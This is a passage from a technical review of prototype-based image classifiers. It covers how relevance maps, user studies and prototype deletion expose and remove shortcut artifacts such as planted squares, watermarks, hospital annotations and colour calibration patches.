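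They also found a limit to the insensitivity that Sixt and colleagues described. The maps changed markedly when they set most of a late layer's weights to zero instead of randomising them. So later layers can still affect the maps, but only if the change to their weights is drastic enough.

On this account, relevance on the yellow square is good evidence that the backbone passes information about the square up to the matching cell, but weaker evidence that a particular prototype uses that information. Sixt and colleagues' concern also persists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such explanations, still lists failing the randomisation check as the typical fault of methods with modified backward rules.

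Comparing each prototype's score with and without the planted square avoids the dispute, because it uses no backward rule. The evidence from deleting prototypes in the CH-100 model didn't use PRP either. PRP is therefore not the only evidence that artifact information spreads across prototypes, though it is the only evidence for the figure of ten out of ten in CH-50.

### PRP, SmoothGrad and Shapley values

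SmoothGrad is a useful cross-check because it averages ordinary gradients, which Sixt and colleagues found to be free of this problem. A plain gradient map of a prototype on its own training image would be blank, because the gradient of ProtoPNet's similarity function is zero at an exact match. SmoothGrad adds noise that moves the image slightly away from the exact match, so the gradient is no longer zero.

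Xu-Darme and colleagues masked up to 2% of each image in order of relevance, using both the prototypes' own training images and new ones. The table gives the average share of the similarity score left after masking the training images, where lower is better. For SmoothGrad, they multiplied the averaged gradient by the pixel values.

| Model and images | Stretched heatmap | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
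| ProtoPNet (VGG-19), cropped birds | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cropped birds | 39% | 37% | 31% |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet-50), cars | 46% | 34% | 31% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), birds | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| ProtoTree (ResNet-50), cars | 96% | 88% | 75% |

PRP did best with ResNet-50, and SmoothGrad did best with VGG-19, the same pattern as on new images. PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies.

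Like the ordering test, this test measures whether the highlighted pixels matter, but not whether a map is specific to its prototype. Xu-Darme and colleagues left out another method, guided backpropagation, because of the randomisation checks. They kept PRP, even though Sixt and colleagues had found the same weakness in its rule.

Partly because of this comparison, Schlinge and colleagues adopted PRP for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. They describe it as computationally intensive, and they tested the relevance maps only on the bird photographs. One of their measures subtracts the average relevance outside the bird from the average inside it, and all three models scored nearly the same. They take this to mean that the models divide their attention between bird and background similarly. The maps may instead mostly reflect the backbone, since all three models used a ResNet-50 with the same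 initial weights.

Estimating *Shapley values* is slower but more principled. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding one part of an image on the score, taken over all the orders in which the parts could be added. *Keep the Faith* (2023) applies this method to ProtoPNet's similarity scores, after minor changes to the architecture. In every experiment, its maps did more than 1,000 times better than ProtoPNet's heatmaps on a measure of how far the score falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. The factor is so large mostly because the score fell so little when pixels were removed in the order the heatmaps ranked them, so it doesn't indicate how Shapley values would compare with PRP.

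## Searching for artifacts that nobody planted

With ordinary data, unlike the marked stop signs, a tester doesn't know whether there is an artifact to find. High test accuracy is weak evidence that there is none, because test images often share the misleading features of the training images, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out.

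The tester has to look through the prototypes for one that responds to something odd, and then check whether the model depends on it. Researchers have tried this on horse photographs and several kinds of medical image.

### A watermark on horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a standard collection of everyday photographs. About 15–20% of its horse images carry a photographer's watermark, and earlier researchers had found that an ordinary classifier used the watermark to recognise horses. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the collection to see whether its prototypes would reveal the same shortcut. They left out the "person" class because many of its images also belong to other classes.

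They then took one test photograph and made PRP maps for the four horse prototypes that matched it best.

| Horse prototype | What it responded to |
|---|---|
| 6 | The horse |
| 4 | A rider |
| 2 | Grass in the background |
| 3 | The watermark |

The ordinary heatmap highlighted the lower left corner of the training image, which contained both the watermark text and grass, so a viewer could not tell which of the two mattered. The PRP map assigned high relevance to parts of the text.

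Gautam and colleagues also sorted the horse prototypes by hand into groups that responded to the horse's face, its legs, riders or the watermark. They dismissed a fifth group, which responded to the background, as insignificant.

They knew about the watermark beforehand and chose the collection partly because of it. Someone without that knowledge would have seen three leading prototypes that respond to something other than the horse, and would have had to decide which of them was a problem. That can't be determined from the maps, which don't distinguish a reasonable clue to a horse, such as a rider, from a weaker one, such as grass.

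They also don't measure how much the model depends on the watermark, since PRP can put relevance on a feature that a prototype hardly uses. Gautam and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy on horse images with the watermark removed, or on images of other animals with it pasted on.

### Two hospitals in one training set

*Demonstrating the risk of imbalanced datasets in Chest x-ray image-based diagnostics* (2022), a later study led by Gautam, measured dependence more directly. It combined chest X-rays from two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which come from different hospital systems. The experimenters controlled how strongly hospital system correlated with diagnosis. They added no marks to the images, so the model could distinguish the hospital systems only by differences already present.

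The experimenters trained 11 ProtoPNets to detect pneumonia, each on 1,099 images with pneumonia and 1,099 without. Across the models, the share of pneumonia images that came from the first hospital rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, while the share of non-pneumonia images from that hospital fell by the same amount. They then tested every model on three sets of images. In one, all the pneumonia images came from the first hospital and all the others from the second. Another reversed this, and the third drew equally on both hospitals for each class.

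With the most unequal training mixtures, accuracy was almost 100% on the test set that matched the training arrangement, near 0% on the reversed set and 50% on the balanced set. A model that identified the hospital perfectly and ignored the lungs would get the same scores.

The model trained on equal shares did best on the balanced set, with 63.89% accuracy. This is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study doesn't give the size of the balanced set, but if each combination of hospital and diagnosis had the same number of images, 63.89% would fit 23 correct answers out of 36, or a multiple of that, such as 46 out of 72. With only 36 images, the standard error would be 8 percentage points.

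Even slightly unequal mixtures lowered accuracy on the balanced set, probably because the hospital became a useful clue to the diagnosis. If 60% of the pneumonia images come from the first hospital and 60% of the others from the second, a model that guesses the diagnosis from the hospital alone is right 60% of the time in training. That is almost as often as the best model was right on balanced test images. In a 70–30 mixture, the same guess is right 70% of the time, which is more often than the best model was.

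A repeat of the study used an easier task, telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Balanced training gave 73.01% on the balanced test set, and unequal mixtures reduced performance less than on the harder task. This fits the same reasoning, because when the task is easier, the hospital has to be a more reliable clue before it predicts the label better than what the model can learn from the lungs.

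From the 60–40 mixture onwards, the PRP maps highlighted text printed on the X-rays, which suggests that the models used it to recognise the hospital. This text can include the time, the patient's orientation or the name of a ward. In the 90–10 model, one non-pneumonia prototype responded to several different annotations from the second hospital, which supplied 90% of the non-pneumonia images. A tester who looked only at the training patch shown for that prototype would have seen just one of those annotations.

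However, the accuracies show only that the models could identify the hospital, and text may not have been the only clue. The hospitals' scanners might also produce slightly different contrast across the whole image, which would be hard to see on a map. Erasing the text and testing the models again would show how much the text contributed.

Balancing the hospitals did not remove every artifact. Some prototypes responded to chest tubes, drips and glucose bottles. Doctors use chest tubes to treat a collapsed lung, which belongs to the non-pneumonia class in this study, so a model can learn to use the absence of a tube as evidence of pneumonia. This link comes from treatment and can exist within a single hospital.

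The maps also accounted for less of the balanced model's behavior. Replacing the lower-ranked half of each image's pixels with random values lowered that model's similarity scores by an average of 48% with PRP's ranking and 53% with the heatmap's. In a model trained on the most unequal mixture, the scores fell by 10% and 13%. Random values can disturb a match, but the comparison suggests that a few highlighted areas describe a model better when it relies on an obvious mark than when it uses subtler evidence.

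### What PIP-Net exposed in medical images

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) searched four collections of medical images. The skin-lesion photographs and a set of bone X-rays were public, and the hip and ankle X-rays came from a Dutch hospital. PIP-Net used between 29 and 119 prototypes per collection, few enough for a person to look at all of them.

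| Images | What some prototypes responded to | Evidence that it affected the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Coloured patches | Pasting patches onto malignant lesions changed most predictions |
| Bone X-rays | Rotated text | The prototype counted towards "normal" |
| Hip X-rays | Text in the upper right corner | None reported |
| Hip X-rays | A view taken in the emergency room | 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to this view |
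| Ankle X-rays | Casts and splints | The prototype counted towards "fracture" |

Researchers already knew about the skin-lesion artifact. Half the photographs of benign lesions include round coloured patches for calibrating colour, and none of the malignant ones do. Nauta and colleagues used outlines of the patches to identify 43 prototypes that overlapped with them often enough to count as related. They then pasted patches onto the malignant test images. The share that the model correctly classified as malignant fell from 67% to 9%, or from about 242 to 33 of the 361 lesions.

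This natural artifact is arranged almost the same way as the yellow square in CH-50, and the accuracies on the marked class are also similar. PIP-Net recognised 100% of benign lesions with patches and 95.6% of those without, a gap of 4.4 points, compared with 5.4 points for stop signs in CH-50. (The lesions with and without patches are different photographs, so this gap is less exact.) But the skin-lesion test also put patches on the other class, which changed the model's accuracy there by 58 points. So a model can rely very strongly on an artifact even when the gap within the marked class is small. CH-50 used a different model and different images, so this result doesn't prove that adding the square to other signs would make the model classify them as stop signs, but it makes that missing test look more important.

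Inspecting the prototypes revealed the X-ray artifacts. PIP-Net's first training stage ignores the class labels, so a prototype can show an oddity in the data that has no effect on the diagnosis. For example, Nauta and colleagues found a prototype from this stage that showed the corner text in the hip X-rays, and they report no evidence that the text influenced the classifier.

The casts were more worrying because their prototype counted towards "fracture" and they appear in follow-up X-rays, which the hospital had meant to exclude. But that prototype also responded to soft tissue in a few images, so even here the label "cast" is a person's summary of what the patches have in common.

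The emergency-room view is the best example of an unexpected finding. Hospital staff take this view only when a patient can't move, and immobile patients are more likely to have a broken hip. Nauta and colleagues noticed the view while inspecting the hip prototypes. When they switched off the prototypes for it, about half of the images taken that way no longer received any evidence for either class. The view doesn't look strange, and recognising it requires some knowledge of how the hospital takes X-rays.

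Inspection can also flag many prototypes as suspect. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a ProtoPNet trained on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. The experimenters judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Only the first of these faults suggests an artifact. Heatmaps can also mark a sound prototype as background, so the flagged prototypes still need to be tested.

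### Telling people what to look for

Experts found most of these artifacts, often with some idea of what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in ordinary classifiers and tested whether the explanations would reveal an artifact to someone who had not heard of it.

They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test a model, they added the artifact to images it had assigned to other classes. They called the model flawed if it then chose the linked class more than 85% of the time. Sound models did so less than 10% of the time.

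They first compared explanation maps by computer, scoring their similarity from near 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. The ideal map for a flawed model would highlight only the artifact. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against this ideal. When the artifact was a blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21, although the models relied on the blur too.

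The maps also produced false positives. Sound models' maps of tagged hand X-rays still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a flawed model, so the tag stood out in the explanation even when it had little effect on the prediction.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the explanation maps of flawed and sound models on the same unmarked images, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. The evidence is less clear, since three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as weak. The maps did differ, but a viewer couldn't tell from an unmarked image that a missing tag caused the difference. It would help to know how much the maps of two sound models differ.

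They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, and told some of them about possible artifacts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only predictions, while others saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts, or the training images with the most influence on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

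| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who knew about the artifacts and saw concept scores tended to reject the flawed model. The method tests concepts that the user supplies, so the scores are useful only if someone thinks of the right concept.

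People who had not been told gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a 4 when they saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores. People who saw only predictions gave both models a median rating of 4. The explanations may therefore have made people slightly more cautious, but a rating of 3 would not keep the model out of use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown artifacts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A good score would show that an explanation carries useful information, but people would still have to notice that information and interpret it correctly.

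Adebayo and colleagues did not test prototype classifiers, whose explanations might have one advantage: a user can look through the stored training patches without first choosing a suspicious test image. If one patch shows a hospital tag, the user might see it, but the heatmap still has to highlight the tag and the user has to recognise it as a problem.

### How people judge prototype explanations

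In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first studies of how people use explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They also tested GradCAM, which draws heatmaps for ordinary classifiers, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions. In all, they ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, who typically had little experience of machine learning.

In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a model's prediction and explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names to stop participants from relying on what they knew about birds. The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

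| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people choose between species, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues also found no significant relationship between participants' ratings of how alike two patches looked and ProtoPNet's similarity scores.

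The low scores may partly reflect how the study presented the models. Pilot studies had shown that the full explanations were too complicated, so participants saw simplified versions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how these models reach a decision. It adds that people are unreliable when rating vague qualities on a fine scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that each study was small and that bird experts would have made the test more realistic.

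HIVE did not ask participants to find artifacts, and its tasks could reward a misleading explanation. A Clever Hans artifact usually leads to a correct prediction. If an explanation persuaded a participant to accept that prediction, HIVE would count the answer as correct, even if the model had recognised a watermark instead of a horse.

### Newer user studies

The user study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* comes closer to an artifact search. The experimenters asked 31 people to inspect the ProtoPNet trained on birds with coloured squares and remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. Participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average (standard deviation 44.6). The experimenters had counted 27 clear cases among the 1,509 prototypes.

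So participants could find many suspect prototypes when they knew what to look for, but they disagreed about how many to remove. They probably removed many that had little to do with the squares. Some of these may have combined a square with part of a bird, which would make the criterion "focused entirely" hard to apply.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) tested a related skill by asking 54 participants whether the patches belonging to each bird, car or pet prototype showed a single concept. If not, participants sorted the patches into two concepts or "something else". This could help with a prototype that responds to both a square and lettering, but the study did not use planted artifacts.

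In *ProDG* (2026), participants saw two explanations of an image and chose the one that fitted it better. One explanation used the classes that the image activated most strongly, and the other used random classes. Participants did significantly better than chance on ImageNet photographs, so they could get useful information from the prototypes. However, the study doesn't show whether they would notice when the classifier reached a correct answer for the wrong reason.

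*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence from a different kind of system, a program that drives a simulated racing car. Two groups of 25 people predicted the program's behaviour, and only one group saw prototypes. The prototypes helped people anticipate failures without raising their overall confidence. However, failures on the track are visible, and a classifier that uses a watermark may show none because its answers can still be correct.

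None of these newer studies hid an artifact in a prototype classifier and asked people to find it without first describing it to them. Such a study could give participants a sound model and a flawed one, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and ask them to name anything suspicious. Some participants would need to see only predictions. The study should also count false alarms, because someone who suspects every prototype will always find the artifact.

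### Searching by computer

A person can't inspect every prototype on every image, and looking only at the strongest matches may miss an artifact. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) calculated how many similarity scores are needed to guarantee a ProtoPNet's decision whatever the remaining scores are. The average was more than ten on every dataset except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An artifact prototype outside the top ten could therefore still affect the decision, though a guarantee is a demanding standard, since the remaining scores may never take the values that would change the outcome.

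*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews automated methods that find unusual groups of images by searching for outliers among a model's explanations or its internal concepts. Its own framework starts with a few images that contain a suspected artifact, learns what they have in common inside the network, and uses this to find more images with the artifact. The paper applies the framework to four medical tasks. Searching for outliers should work best when an artifact is fairly rare, so it may be less suited to the hospital mixtures, where an annotation style could appear on most images of a class.

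*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates more of the search by using an AI agent that lists features that might affect a classifier, runs experiments to see how the classifier's confidence changes, and revises the list. The agent looks for features, such as a particular setting or lighting, that raise or lower confidence while the object is still present. This is closer to the tests with the yellow square than to reading heatmaps, because the agent checks its guesses against the classifier's output. It can still miss an artifact that is not on its list, and faint traces of image compression would be difficult to find.

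### What planted tests can predict

A planted test is better for exposing a weak search method than for proving that a method will work elsewhere. The yellow square is bright, always in the same place and familiar to the people looking for it. If they can't identify it in a heatmap, they are unlikely to spot a faint artifact that nobody suspects. But a method that reveals the square may still fail on less visible artifacts, just as the maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested showed the hospital tag but largely failed to show the blur.

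How much a model relies on artifacts also depends on the difficulty of the task. Stop signs are easy to recognise, and the CH-50 model learned them well despite the squares. But even a slight imbalance between hospitals lowered accuracy on pneumonia, which is much harder to recognise. A test that plants artifacts on easy images can therefore underestimate how much a model will rely on them in harder ones. It is safer to plant the test artifact in the kind of images the model will actually classify.

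CH-20 is the planted test closest to the horse watermark because the shares of marked images are similar. The CH-20 model recognised most unmarked stop signs, which suggests that the horse model might also do well without the watermark. This prediction is uncertain because horses vary much more than stop signs.

Real collections can contain several artifacts, such as the annotations, tubes and drips in the chest X-rays. Gautam and colleagues say that their method still needs testing with more than one artifact per class. Experimenters can count how many planted artifacts a search has missed, but when they find the text on an X-ray in a natural collection, they still don't know whether other artifacts remain.

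Once a search has found a natural artifact, experimenters can sometimes turn it into a planted one. For example, experimenters pasted coloured patches onto images of malignant lesions to measure the classifier's reliance on them, which the prototypes could suggest but not measure. The same approach would work for a watermark or printed text, but not for the emergency-room view of a hip, because nobody can paste a camera angle onto an existing X-ray. Testing that shortcut requires images of patients who had the emergency view but no fracture, and of patients with a fracture who had the standard view.

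## Removing suspect prototypes from a trained model

Once a search has found an artifact prototype, the simplest repair is to delete it. Gautam and colleagues tried this on three of their four stop-sign models. They used the heatmaps to pick out the suspect prototypes, and tested each model before deleting them, after deleting them, and again after retraining the last layer. The table gives the share of stop signs that each model labelled "stop".

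| Model | Deleted | Test signs | Before | After deletion | After last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-100 | Stop prototypes 6 and 8 | With square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| | | Without square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| CH-50 | Stop prototypes 4 and 9 | With square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | Without square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| BD-15 | Speed-limit prototype 4 | With square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
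| | | Without square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

### The rebound in CH-100

In CH-100, the heatmaps seemed at first to have identified the right prototypes. Gautam and colleagues deleted each of the ten stop prototypes in turn, and then each pair. Accuracy on marked signs fell only when prototype 6 or 8 was deleted, and it fell furthest when both were. With both deleted, the model recognised fewer marked signs than bare ones, so the square no longer helped it.

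Refitting the last layer undid most of this. Marked signs went back up to 88.8%, more than 50 points above bare ones. The last layer receives only similarity scores, so the scores of the remaining 48 prototypes must still have contained information about the square. That information probably came from the eight remaining stop prototypes, though the refit could also have used the 40 prototypes of other classes.

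The one-by-one deletions didn't reveal this because they kept the other weights fixed. They can show which prototypes the current decision depends on, but not which ones respond weakly to the square and would matter only if their weights were larger.

Weak responses can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose each of the eight remaining stop prototypes has a similarity of 0.8 on a marked stop sign and 0.5 on a bare stop sign or a yield sign. The two deleted prototypes had 4.5 on the marked sign and 0.5 on the others. The strongest rival class scores 9 on every sign, so the model answers "stop" only when the stop score is above 9.

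| Stop prototypes in use | Marked stop sign | Bare stop sign | Yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, weight 1 | 15.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Remaining eight, weight 1 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Remaining eight, weight 2 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The square adds only 0.3 to each of the eight similarities, but at a weight of 2 this raises the score by $8\times0.3\times2=4.8$ points, enough to restore the old decision. If the rivals' scores stay fixed, the refitted weight must be above 1.41 for the model to accept the marked stop sign and below 2.25 for it to reject the yield sign. At every weight in that range, the model also rejects the bare stop sign. ProtoPNet's last-layer penalty doesn't prevent the weight from increasing, because it applies only to weights between a prototype and a class other than its own.

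Accuracy on bare signs stayed at 38.2% after the refit, which Gautam and colleagues took as evidence that the model had not learned meaningful features of stop signs. The refit presumably used the CH-100 training images, since they mention no others. If so, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because every stop sign in that set has a square on it and refitting on them would not have encouraged the model to give weight to prototypes that recognise bare signs.

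Gautam and colleagues don't explain why the deletion raised accuracy on bare signs from 6.5% to 38.2%. Similarity scores are never negative, so deleting prototypes that favour "stop" over every rival could not have raised this figure. At least one of the two deleted prototypes must therefore have had a larger weight for some rival class than for "stop". That would fit a model that treats a missing square as evidence against a stop sign, but checking this would require the last-layer weights.

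### The other two stop-sign models

After the deletion, CH-50 still recognised every stop sign marked with the square, but only 93.0% of bare ones. If the deletion had worked, the two rates would have been about the same. If the test set has 597 stop signs, as the published percentages suggest, the model missed 42 bare signs after the deletion, compared with 32 before, and adding the square still corrected every error.

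Refitting brought the misses back down to 33. Prototypes 4 and 9 had evidently helped the model to recognise bare signs.

In BD-15, the deletion barely weakened the backdoor. Under the same assumption about the test set, the model failed to recognise 591 marked stop signs. Deleting speed-limit prototype 4 corrected 33 of these errors, and refitting the last layer brought back 24. If a single prototype was responsible for the backdoor, it was not the one the heatmap indicated. PRP assigned relevance to the square for nearly all ten prototypes.

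The backdoor might also work partly by keeping the stop prototypes from matching the lettering when the square is nearby. Deleting speed-limit prototypes would not restore those matches. Comparing the stop prototypes' similarity scores with and without the square would show whether this happens.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that pruning is unsuitable because information about the artifact is entangled throughout the network. Their deletion experiments support this for the prototypes that remained, although they tested only one trained model of each kind. Similarly, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single layer accounts for a shortcut in ordinary networks.

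### Switching off the colour patches in PIP-Net

Nauta and colleagues had more success with PIP-Net and the skin-lesion photographs, in which coloured calibration patches appear only beside benign lesions. They had already used outlines of the patches to identify 43 patch-related prototypes, so they did not have to judge heatmaps by eye. A prototype counted as patch-related if at least 20% of the image regions where it appeared overlapped a patch. They set the last-layer weights of these prototypes to zero and did not refit anything.

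| Test images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Malignant, without a patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Pasting a patch into images of malignant lesions lowered the model's accuracy on them by about 58 percentage points before the repair and by 3.6 points, or 13 of the 361 lesions, afterward. This is strong evidence that the repair reduced the model's reliance on patches, because the test adds them to the class where they mislead the model. The remaining drop could come from leftover reliance on the patches or from patches covering useful parts of the image.

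Removing the 43 suspect prototypes lowered accuracy on the full test set only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.5%. Part of the loss was on benign lesions without patches, so some of the removed prototypes probably responded to things other than patches. The number of prototypes in use fell from 113 to 75. In benign images with patches, the average number of relevant prototypes found fell from 13.6 to 2.6, which was still enough for the model to classify the images correctly.

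On the hip X-rays, however, removing the prototypes for the emergency-room view made PIP-Net abstain on about half of the images taken that way. Abstaining is safer than a diagnosis based on how the hospital took the picture, but it leaves the doctor without an answer for many of the patients most likely to have a fracture.

This success is consistent with the rebound in CH-100, where deletion alone also appeared to work and the square regained its influence only after the refit. Nauta and colleagues leave refitting to future work, so nobody knows whether the patches would regain their influence too. BD-15 is a fairer comparison with PIP-Net, because its artifact also pulls images towards a wrong class. Deletion alone raised accuracy on marked images by 5.5 points in BD-15 and by 56.6 points in PIP-Net.

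### Searching for accurate models that obey a deletion

Refitting after every deletion takes time, and the result may be useless. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* presents a faster method, Proto-RSet. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that perform almost equally well on a task. Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and looks for every set of last-layer weights whose loss on the training images is below a limit $\theta$, usually 10% above the lowest possible loss.

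Let $w^*$ be the best weights, $\ell(w^*)$ their loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$. The acceptable weights are then approximately those that satisfy

$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)\;\le\;\theta-\ell(w^*).$$

This region is an ellipsoid. Deleting prototype $j$ means requiring $w_j=0$, which cuts a flat slice through it. Any point in the slice is a model that obeys the deletion and still fits the training images well. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists, and the software warns the user. Under this approximation, the smallest possible rise in the loss is

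$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}} .$$

A prototype is easy to delete if its weight is small or if other prototypes can replace it. In one example, deleting prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415.

That compensation is useful when both prototypes show parts of a bird, but when both respond to a square, it can restore the shortcut, as it did in CH-100. Proto-RSet guarantees that the deleted prototype has no weight and that the model fits its training images, but the model can still rely on a shortcut that helps it fit those images.

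The user study tested the method on the ProtoPNet trained on bird images with coloured squares in random positions. The experimenters deliberately chose a model that did much better on the marked training images than on unmarked validation images. They then applied the participants' deletions in several ways.

| How the prototypes were removed | Average computing time | Change in accuracy on unmarked images |
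|---|---|---|
| Weights set to zero | Almost none | −6.4 points |
| Weights set to zero, last layer retrained | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

Proto-RSet matched ordinary retraining in accuracy and took a quarter of the time. Retraining kept the weights of deleted prototypes low only through a penalty, so those prototypes could regain some influence, which Proto-RSet prevents.

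The study doesn't measure how far reliance on the squares fell, since nobody tested the repaired models on birds with another species' square. In the repaired model of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases, the experimenters found seven prototypes whose boxes still lay mostly on a square. A prototype can depend on a square even when its box doesn't show it, so the number that did may be higher. The remaining participants may also have been better than average at the task, because the experimenters had rejected 20 of the original 51 for finding too few of the clear cases or deleting too many prototypes from unmarked images.

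### A prototype that could not go

In the skin-lesion example, the experimenters flagged 10 of the 21 prototypes and wanted to delete them. Proto-RSet allowed nine of the deletions, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. It rejected the tenth with a warning, and when the experimenters deleted that prototype anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They then added 25 prototypes taken from random patches of the training images. They deleted the nine that showed mostly background, along with all ten original suspects. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original. The tenth suspect had been necessary only because no other prototype in the original model could replace it.

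A warning doesn't distinguish a prototype that captures something medically useful from one that captures a strong artifact, because both reduce the loss on the training images. In a set like CH-100, where the square predicts the class perfectly, the software might well protect the prototypes that most need to be removed. The 71.0% also doesn't show that the repaired model relies less on artifacts, because no test image had an artifact added or removed.

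### Why the results differ

The effect of removing suspect prototypes depends largely on how many the model can spare. Nauta and colleagues switched off more than a third of PIP-Net's prototypes, and the model still had enough left to classify most lesions. Gautam and colleagues deleted two of ten stop prototypes. If all ten respond to the square, deleting every artifact prototype would leave the model with none for that class.

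Enouen and Galhotra saw a similar contrast when six people removed suspect concepts from two kinds of model. PIP-Net had learned roughly 100 to 200 prototypes, while the post-hoc concept bottleneck model had about 10 to 30 named concepts. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images.

| Model and images | Original | After removal | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
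| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% |
| Post-hoc model, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% |

Removal improved PIP-Net slightly, by no more than the usual variation between runs, and made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that a model with few concepts relies on the shortcut instead of the useful concepts, so it has little else to classify with once the shortcut is removed. Bontempelli and colleagues had predicted that a strong artifact would leave ProtoPNet's other prototypes poor, and that refitting the last layer couldn't improve them.

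PIP-Net's design may also confine an artifact to fewer prototypes, because its prototypes share a fixed total at each position, as *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) notes. In ProtoPNet, all ten stop prototypes can match the same square at full strength. An artifact can still spread in PIP-Net because neighbouring positions can also contain information about the patch, and the coloured patches did spread over 43 prototypes. But Nauta and colleagues could use their outlines to find those prototypes, whereas Gautam and colleagues had only the heatmaps.

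The proportion of a class's images that carry the artifact matters because it affects what else the model learns. Half of the benign lesions had no patch, so PIP-Net needed other evidence to recognise them. CH-100 had no stop signs without the square, and its model learned little about the signs themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because half of the stop signs in CH-50 had no square and deletion failed there too. The useful prototypes in CH-50 remained after deletion, but the square still influenced the model.

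Refitting a model after removing prototypes can reintroduce a shortcut if the training data still contain it. Enouen and Galhotra retrained PIP-Net on the original biased images, and most of its small gain disappeared. In the post-hoc model, retraining replaced deleted background concepts with new ones. "Harbor" and "lake" had been among the leading concepts for waterbirds, and "water" was among them after retraining.

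Images that break the link between artifact and class have the opposite effect. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined a method that refits the last layer of an ordinary network to remove such links. Refitting set 96% of the weights to zero on skin lesions and 65% on Waterbirds, which pruned the layer without anyone inspecting the features. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), an ordinary classifier had learned to associate a planted patch with cars. Adding the patch to other images changed 33.5% of its predictions before an update on relevant counterexamples and about 10% afterward. The update also raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5%. The patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in a classifier that had never learned the shortcut, so the updated classifier still relied on it to some extent.

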